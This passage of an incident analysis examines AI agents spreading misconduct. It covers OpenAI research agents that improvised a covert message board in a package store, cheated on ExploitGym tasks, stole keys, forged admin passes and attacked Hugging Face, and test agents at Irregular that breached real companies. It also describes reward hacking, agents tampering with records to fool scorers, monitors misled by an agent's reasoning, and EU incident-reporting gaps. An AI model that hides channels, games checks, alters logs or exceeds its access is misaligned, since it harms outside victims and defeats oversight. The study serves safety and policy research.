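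When many people fall ill after drinking from one well, investigators usually compare the share who fell ill among those who drank from it with the share among those who did not. For the Hugging Face attack, only the equivalent of the first figure exists. The investigators' transcripts come mainly from agents that used the board, so they cannot show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents would have attacked Hugging Face unaided. Some might have, since an agent looking for its missing protein file had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May.

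A comparison over time partly fills this gap. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in activity against Hugging Face when one of them confirmed that it could extract files, and participation then rose rapidly to over 90%. Nearly all the agents were probably willing to join because they shared a model and had similar tasks, but contagion explains why so many joined within hours of one discovery, using credentials and methods that a few agents had posted.

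The 90% figure would probably not apply to an ordinary group of agents, because these 533 had already looked for a way around their tasks and had stayed on a board devoted largely to cheating. Some may also have joined only briefly.

### A board that agents invented again

OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the store, but agents had a new board within days. OpenAI notes that the research model behind the new board had been in training while the first board existed. The behaviour might therefore have survived in the model's weights after the messages were gone.

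Some evidence supports this. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI reviewed agents' written reasoning from training and found that some had learned to communicate through improvised channels. This sometimes helped them succeed, so training reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

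But as far as anyone knows, the agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board to learn from. The conditions that led them to start it were present in July too, when agents had tasks they could not complete and a store where they could see one another's traces. OpenAI thinks the habit began with an approved collaboration tool, which had taught its models that working with other agents is worthwhile. A model with that training might have invented a board in July even without the one in May.

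The founder's reasoning is also inconclusive. It first created folders to find out whether it could extract information from the store, and only later wrote that it could "communicate via cache names", meaning the names of the folders. This reads more like a discovery than a remembered technique, but a model can learn a tendency in training without recalling where it came from.

A direct test would train two copies of the model on the same tasks, one with access to a board and one without, and then give both an empty store. Comparing versions saved before and after 12 May would take less work but be less conclusive, because the later version would also have had more of every other kind of training. OpenAI reports neither comparison. Training probably made the research model more likely to improvise a channel, but it is unproven that the first board contributed.

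The behaviour could also have passed to other models through distillation. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the research model had generated training data for other models. No evidence shows that the behaviour spread this way, but the subliminal learning experiments show why someone should check the model's lineage as well as the text it produced.

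### A key that another model found

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrators' passes, which let anyone who had it forge a pass. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. They used these to forge a new pass and regain administrator access, and from there they reached other parts of OpenAI's cloud systems.

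This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, but had received different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It did not need to have learned anything from the research model, no agent had to persuade it, and the earlier agents did not have to be running.

The evidence for contagion is strong here because the earlier agents had stolen the material. The later agents were also capable hackers and might have found another way in, but they could not have found this key there if no one had left it.

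Each of the three routes also needs its own remedy. Closing the board would have cut off the messages, but a model that had learned to improvise channels could have built another channel. Retraining that model would not have removed the stolen key. OpenAI had to replace the key and remove everything the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories they had used for messages.

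### What OpenAI blames

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It sees reward hacking, a familiar problem, as underlying these factors.

It found examples of reward hacking in the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied the software and received a reward. Reviews of the training runs showed that this kind of cheating became more common over time, as did attempts to probe the surrounding systems.

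Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

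Persistence gave the agents time to look for a way around the problem. OpenAI found that agents it allowed to reason longer were more likely to use the board. This effect is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because agents with unsolvable tasks also work longer. The two effects probably reinforced each other.

Messages then gave individual agents abilities they would not have had alone. OpenAI writes that the board was an unfamiliar situation for its models, because they had been trained to collaborate through an official tool and not through improvised channels. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, which resembles the tendency to trust other agents that Reid and colleagues described.

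OpenAI also stresses that its commercial products have safeguards that were absent here. In early experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. OpenAI does not say whether the agents in those experiments could read messages from hundreds of other agents that were already cheating. This matters because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently after reading such messages.

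OpenAI says less about people's decisions in its list of causes, although it includes them in its timeline. Staff saw signs of the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken over the store. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals. If someone had stopped the tests in June, the July attack would probably not have happened when it did, whatever the models had learned.

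### How the investigators traced the spread

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their first source was a copy of the board's storage area, which contained about 20 million entries. Agents began their messages with "zz" so they would appear at the top of the list, and the investigators used this prefix to pick out 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The entries yielded about 6,000 reassembled files and about 63,000 ordinary messages.

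The second source was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. At first the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check of sampled messages about the attack showed that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the board, whether or not it had attacked anyone, and found many more.

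The investigators then had AI agents search every transcript for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six. The investigators conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. With a sample of 100, the true share could be slightly below 95%, but the set of transcripts is clearly close to complete.

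The investigators also needed to know which agents had read which messages. An AI model picked out from the transcripts the most important messages that each agent had written, and those that it had read and acted on. The investigators matched the two lists to connect the agents that wrote messages with those that read them. This let them trace the search for credentials from the founder's request on 9 July to the agent that answered it the next day, and then to the hundreds of agents that used what it had found.

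Finally, the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave times only for the beginning and end of each agent's run. Agents often learned the time while they worked, for example by checking a computer's clock, and the investigators estimated the times in between by spacing the steps evenly. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:20, and took 40 steps between, they would date its tenth step to 14:05. But if the first step had taken 15 minutes and the rest had been quick, the tenth would have happened at about 14:16.

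To check the method, the investigators hid known times and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. Most of these checks covered periods when agents had seen the time often. The method can therefore reliably show that hundreds of agents joined after the discovery on 11 July, but not always which of two agents had an idea first.

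### Missing and altered records

The transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' board activity that week. Some were cut off early, and others lost material when an agent's working environment crashed and went back to an earlier state. Such a reset also erased the agent's recent memory, and one agent later found its own messages on the board and noted that it did not remember sending them. Agents also communicated elsewhere, such as through files on outside services, but the investigators believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

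The agents had altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain commands that did something other than what the record shows. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. More skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. The copy of the board may also be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access and might have been able to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much, but they cannot rule it out.

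AI agents also did most of the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could not have read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, invented some differences between sets of data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

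The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. The main counts and the timeline are fairly reliable because they are based on several kinds of records and broadly agree with what OpenAI and Hugging Face found. The percentages for agents' motives are less reliable.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published text, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreement excluded the events of May and 19 July, and the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

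Outsiders have therefore examined only the spread through messages in depth. Only OpenAI has provided evidence that training helped revive the board and that a second model reused a stolen key. The investigators also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents.

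## Similar breaches at several developers, and how to tell a shared cause from contagion

By late September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, and OpenAI had acknowledged another such case besides the Hugging Face attack. Most of these breaches happened in tests built by one contractor, Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv. That shared source could explain why four competitors reported the same kind of failure within two months, even if the behaviour was not passing from model to model.

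### The cases

Before releasing their models, developers use Irregular's tests to measure how well the models can hack. The breaches happened mainly in capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and bring back a flag, as in ExploitGym. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them.

| Developer and model | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Tester | Stated cause |
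|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, internal research model | April or later | 30 July | Irregular | The same, after a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Google: Gemini | May | 18 September | Irregular | Improper internet access; in one case a fictional company shared a real one's name |
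| OpenAI: models not named | Unclear | 4 August | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake; a fictional name matched a real domain |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | 5 August | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake |
| OpenAI: internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 21 July | OpenAI | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5; OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | Late July | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Internet access allowed on purpose, without clear limits on its use |

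The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic found one incident, from January, only in August, among transcripts that its first search had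 missed.

OpenAI (2026) reported that in its own case involving Irregular, a model exploited a basic weakness in a real website and then operated the site with credentials it had found. Meta said little except that Irregular's misconfiguration was to blame and, in a statement quoted by The News, that its model had exploited a vulnerability much as other companies' models had. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1.

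Google confirmed Gemini's three breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. In one, Gemini guessed a password at a real company that had the same name as the fictional one in the test. In the other two, it searched the web for that name and came across other companies' credentials in public repositories.

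The last two cases in the table did not involve Irregular. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox to reach Hugging Face, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open. The UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the Hugging Face attack and the Irregular cases as one story. That is sensible, because correcting Irregular's settings would not have protected OpenAI's package store.

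### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. The engineers who wrote the scenario gave the company a name they believed was fictional, but it matched a little-known real domain. Most models attacked the simulated company at the internal addresses they had been given, but in a handful of runs, models went to the real domain.

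Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with that rate. The incidents were hard to notice because the logs of a hacking test record hacking even when nothing has gone wrong.

The shared name explains OpenAI's case, the Opus 4.7 runs and at least one of Google's breaches. It does not explain the malicious package or the research model's attack, and Anthropic says each of its first three incidents used a different scenario. The Irregular cases all involved an open connection. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the models had been told there was no connection, which made the problem worse. Irregular is therefore right that the breaches had a common source, but one badly chosen name is too narrow an explanation.

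The name does affect the count of victims. Excluding Anthropic's January incident, the developers' disclosures mention eight breached organisations: three for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Irregular's account implies that several developers' models attacked the same domain. If models from all four developers did, there were at most five separate victims.

Larger totals have the same weakness. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October. These could come from far fewer independent failures.

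### When the pattern became visible

The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so it knew of the whole group of incidents by the end of the month.

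Outsiders knew much less. After Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was fair, since only one of them involved Irregular. Outsiders could first see the pattern on 4 August, when OpenAI also named Irregular. Meta's case followed a day later.

By 7 August, news outlets had reported the connection, including Semafor in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). ITPro noted in *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, but it declined to say (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Google said it had not needed to announce the breaches because its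 safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped itself each time.

Outsiders could link the two mistakes because Anthropic and OpenAI both named their contractor. If each had written only "an external partner", outsiders would have seen two similar mistakes and no evidence of a link.

The breach by Opus 4.6 in January was the first real opportunity to find the problem. If someone had noticed the breach then, Irregular might have closed the connection before the incidents of April and May. The SC Media commentary recommends that testers record the configuration behind every run. With such records, a tester that discovered one breach could identify every client whose tests had used the same faulty settings.

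### What failure rates can and cannot show

Systems with a common cause of failure fail together more often than their separate failure rates would suggest. Suppose two systems each fail on 5% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of days. Correlation measures how closely the failures go together, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for systems that always fail on the same days. For two systems with the same failure rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is:

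p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both systems fail on the same day is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%, more than ten times the 0.25% chance if their failures were independent. When one system fails, the other has a 52.5% chance of failing the same day, so it makes a poor backup.

Such a correlation can come from either a shared cause or contagion. The rates above would result if a shared fault broke both systems on 2.56% of days and each failed independently 2.5% of the time on the remaining days. They would also result if each system failed by itself on about 3.76% of days and passed the failure to a working partner about 34% of the time. Daily counts would look the same in both cases, however long someone kept them.

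An experiment would show whether the cause was contagion or a shared fault. Cutting the link between the systems would reduce joint failures to about 0.14% of days if the cause was contagion, but would change nothing if it was a shared fault. Repairing the shared part would reduce joint failures to about 0.06% of days if the cause was a shared fault, but would not stop contagion.

Nobody ran this experiment on Irregular's tests, but the available evidence strongly favours a common cause. Anthropic reports that each run involved a single copy of Claude that made no attempt to coordinate with other agents. After finding the January incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of tests and from training, and found no other cases as severe. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.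 The breaches are concentrated in the tests that had the faulty connection. This does not show that the models would behave well elsewhere, since many other environments probably gave them no route to a real target.

OpenAI says that the UK institute identified 19 events in its test in which agents exceeded their instructions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left publicly accessible. In the other, it exposed a server to the internet without using anything another agent had left. The token passed from one agent to another, but the agents' readiness to go beyond the test probably came from the models themselves and their shared instructions. The institute acknowledged that it had not told agents how they could use the internet.

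### Why the models took the opportunity

The open connection made the Irregular breaches possible, but it did not force a model to attack anyone. Irregular argues that the breaches are weak evidence about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That explains how the models were able to break in, but not why they did.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it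 stopped. Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, continued on most reruns. Google's report that Gemini stopped three times is therefore only weak evidence that Gemini is safer.

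Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This resembles contagion, with a false belief passing from the agent to the system checking it. In a related experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier reasoning, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions and their results might therefore have done better.

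### Evidence that models err alike

Researchers were studying shared errors well before these incidents. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined groups of deployed systems that classified text, images or speech. Across 11 datasets, there were cases that every system in a group got wrong. When one system improved, the gains were mostly on cases that another system already got right, so they rarely helped people whom every system had failed.

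Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They found the 60% agreement on wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options in a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider had more strongly correlated errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. A company that buys its backup from another leading developer may therefore gain little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) predicts which models will fail together from estimated differences in how they were made.

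Models can give the same wrong answers without having learned from one another. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and if a test's answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. A shared mistake on a multiple-choice test also does not show that two agents would take the same harmful action.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, provides evidence about harmful actions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think the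 agents could make such deployments very hard to stop. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary, puts the number of misalignment incidents analysed at 44.

A total of 44 is not a failure rate, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not. Companies are also hard to compare because the study let them redact or anonymise their private information, or withdraw without an announcement. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. Those terms probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but an investigator needs to compare companies to explain why their models misbehave in similar ways.

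The companies may use training methods that produce the same bad habits. Their models may have learned from one another's outputs. Or each company's models may have developed the behaviour separately, for unrelated reasons. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What training records should show | What should reduce the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | It grows at the same stage of training in each company, even without the others' data | Changing that stage |
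| Training on one another's outputs | It appears first in one company's model, then in models trained on that model's text | Retraining without that text |
| Independent origin | It begins at different stages and takes different forms | Different changes at each company |

Shared training methods are the most likely explanation for general habits such as cheating on tests. Reinforcement learning can reward this cheating, as it did in OpenAI's research model. If several companies bought the same flawed training task from one supplier, their models could also learn the same trick without any contact with each other.

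Training on one another's outputs is a more plausible explanation when models share a peculiar behaviour, such as the same unusual excuse for cheating. None of the distillation allegations described earlier involves one of these four companies copying another, but all four could have trained on one another's text from the web. Because of subliminal learning, an investigator could not rule this out just by reading the training data.

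Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 shows that the question is hard to answer even inside one company. Its researchers examined models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series to find where the biased reasoning came from. They found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but the behaviour did not become more common during that training, which suggests the training did not directly reward it. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning, but the researchers did not find a definitive root cause.

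## The European Union's incident-reporting rules

Outside investigators could trace the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to give them its records. A reporting law can get facts from companies unwilling to share them. In July 2025, the European Union and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires incident reports under Article 73, which covers AI systems in high-risk uses, and Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

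### What companies have to report

Both duties concern a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) of the Act defines by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
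- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not qualify.

Article 73 applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system and market it under their own name. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. That restriction would protect evidence of contagion, such as an infected agent's settings file.

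Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds deadlines for incident reports and specifies what they should contain. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that has not signed still has to report, but without fixed deadlines.

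| | Article 73 | Article 55 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Those providers, if they have signed |
| To whom | The authority of the country where the incident occurred, or the AI Office if one company made both system and model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same as Article 55 |
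| Causal link | Established or reasonably likely | No rule beyond the definition | Direct or indirect involvement of the model, established or reasonably likely |
| Latest first report | 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
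| Contents | No list in the article; the Commission has drafted a template | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Dates, harm, victims, model, chain of events and response, with a root-cause analysis later |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories of the Code must send the office an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

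The Code's list of what an incident report must contain is the most useful part of these rules for tracing how failures spread. The root-cause analysis must cover the inputs that contributed to the model's behaviour, which could include a message from another agent. Signatories must also report patterns connected to the incident that they found while monitoring the model, including data on near misses. But these details are part of a serious incident report, and a near miss by itself does not require one.

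Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a near miss can still oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework and update its Model Report, the safety document it prepares for each model. Signatories give these documents to the AI Office, which might therefore learn about the near miss.

### What the Omnibus changed

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may cover almost no systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, kept that start date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a provider can reasonably argue that it has no high-risk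 system and therefore nothing to report.

The Omnibus also postponed some duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system, including the duty to tell the provider about a serious incident. Providers often depend on deployers for that information.

Some systems may stay outside Article 73 even after 2027. The Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep selling an old hiring tool without ever having to report its failures. Replacing the tool's base model might well count as a significant change, but the Act does not settle this.

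The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the final version should apply from 2 August 2026, but the draft still appears to be the latest.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

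### Incidents with several systems

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) say in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance assumes each incident is a single event caused by a single system. They argue that serious harm can instead come from systems that react to one another, or from many small events that add up. Their examples include German fuel prices, which rose when pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated traders drove share prices down within minutes. They want the guidance to cover interactions and cumulative harm explicitly. The Commission is not known to have published a later version that does so.

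The best reply is that the Act itself covers more than the draft. It includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and nothing in Article 3(49) or Article 73 requires that system to be the only cause. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, interprets "indirectly" as including an output that starts a further chain of decisions, such as when a person acts on an AI system's mistake. The argument applies equally if another AI agent acts on the mistake. On this reading, each provider whose high-risk system contributed to a serious incident has its own duty to report.

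The guidelines are not legally binding, though Fernández Ashman and her co-authors also describe them as binding from August 2026. Commission guidance explains the law but cannot narrow it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Authorities and companies will probably follow the guidelines anyway, so an unclear final version would still leave incidents unreported.

The reply works well for a chain, where each system's contribution is identifiable, but less well when no single system made a difference. Suppose ten pricing agents push up the price of an essential product, and the price would have risen just as much with any nine of them. Each provider could truthfully say that removing its agent would have changed nothing. The Act does not specify whether that would release all ten providers from reporting.

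A larger gap concerns harm that is serious only in total. Suppose a copied instruction leads agents at 400 companies to destroy records worth €500 each. The total loss is €200,000, but no provider sees a loss it would call serious, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to add up the losses. The Code lets a signatory combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is already serious.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, also found that the AI Act's reporting rules contain no method for detecting harm that spreads "at scale across the value chain", although the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions such harm. They designed an eight-step test for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied it to ten cases. One step groups incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules for financial companies already require. This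 allowed them to treat the sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, about 6,700 images an hour at their peak, as one severe case, although a single image might have scored only two or three out of five. The exercise does not measure how many incidents European authorities miss.

Covering the critics' examples would require changing the Act's list of high-risk uses as well as the guidance. The list does not include fuel pricing or share trading, so Article 73 would not normally apply to a repeat of either case.

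Another of their complaints, that the draft gives outsiders no way to report, is now partly out of date. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These are for suspected violations of the Act, so a researcher who discovers contagion that breaks no rule still has no obvious place to report it.

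### A trait that passes through distillation

Suppose a European company builds a hiring tool on a model that another developer distilled from a third company's model. The tool marks down older applicants because of a bias that came from the third company's model.

From December 2027, the hiring company would have to report the bias if it infringed equality law seriously enough. The Commission's draft guidance concentrates on infringements that affect rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The report would go to the country where the discrimination happened. The company would have no duty under Article 73 if it had used the same model in an ordinary customer-service chatbot, because customer service is not on the high-risk list.

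The report would probably reveal only the last link. The company could test the base model and find out that the bias was there before it built the tool. It could not easily identify the teacher unless the student's developer had named the teacher in its public training summary.

If the student's developer is subject to Article 55, it may have to send the AI Office a separate report. Under the Code, it would have to investigate the factors behind the biased answers, including the teacher. But a developer that had distilled a competitor's model without permission would be as reluctant to name the teacher in this report as in its public summary. The teacher's developer might never hear about the incident. If a developer found and removed the inherited bias before it did any harm, no one would have to report it.

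### An instruction that crosses three companies

In the earlier example, company A's agent posted an infected text, company B's agent saved it and passed it on, and company C's agent deleted a customer's files. If these are ordinary office agents, Article 73 requires nothing from A, B or C, because none of the agents is high-risk. The lost files also may not amount to serious harm to property.

Suppose C's agent helps to control a water supply, and the instruction causes a serious and irreversible disruption. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of C's agent will have two days to report it. If C bought the agent, the provider is the seller, but the two days start when either C or the seller becomes aware of the disruption. The first report would probably identify C's agent and the harm. It would include the message from B only if C had kept a log of what its agent read and someone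 had recognised the message as the cause.

B's agent contributed indirectly, so if that agent were also high-risk, its provider could have its own duty to report. But B's provider can't report a link it doesn't know about, and neither can A's. The authority would have to ask B for its logs, and neither company has to keep logs for this purpose if its agent is not high-risk.

A model developer might know more than any of the three companies. If all their agents used the same model through its developer's servers, the developer could search its records for the copied text and might find the whole chain. Article 55 could require it to report the incident if the model had systemic risk. If the companies used different models, or ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer would have all the records.

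### A model that never reached the market

Article 55's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Article 2(8) also exempts pre-release research, testing and development from the Act. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

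Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. A model for which OpenAI has a reporting duty was therefore at least indirectly involved. OpenAI could object that its customers never received the tested version, which had its safeguards against hacking switched off. But changing a model's safeguards does not obviously make it a different model.

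Article 55 might also cover the research model if OpenAI developed it from the same large pre-training run as one of its commercial models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything that a provider develops from one such run as part of the same model's life cycle. Two unreleased models that had done exactly the same thing could then have different legal positions because of how the company built them.

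The attack also may not have done the kind of harm that Article 3(49) lists. The agents did not kill anyone or shut down critical infrastructure, though the stolen code and compromised servers might count as serious harm to property. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies more clearly, because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 25 July.

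Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If only the research model had taken part, it would be much less certain that the attack was reportable, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack.

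This gap matters because developers run their most dangerous tests before they release a model. Even if Anthropic had immediately noticed the January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it would have had a good argument that the exclusion for pre-release testing meant it did not have to report the breach.

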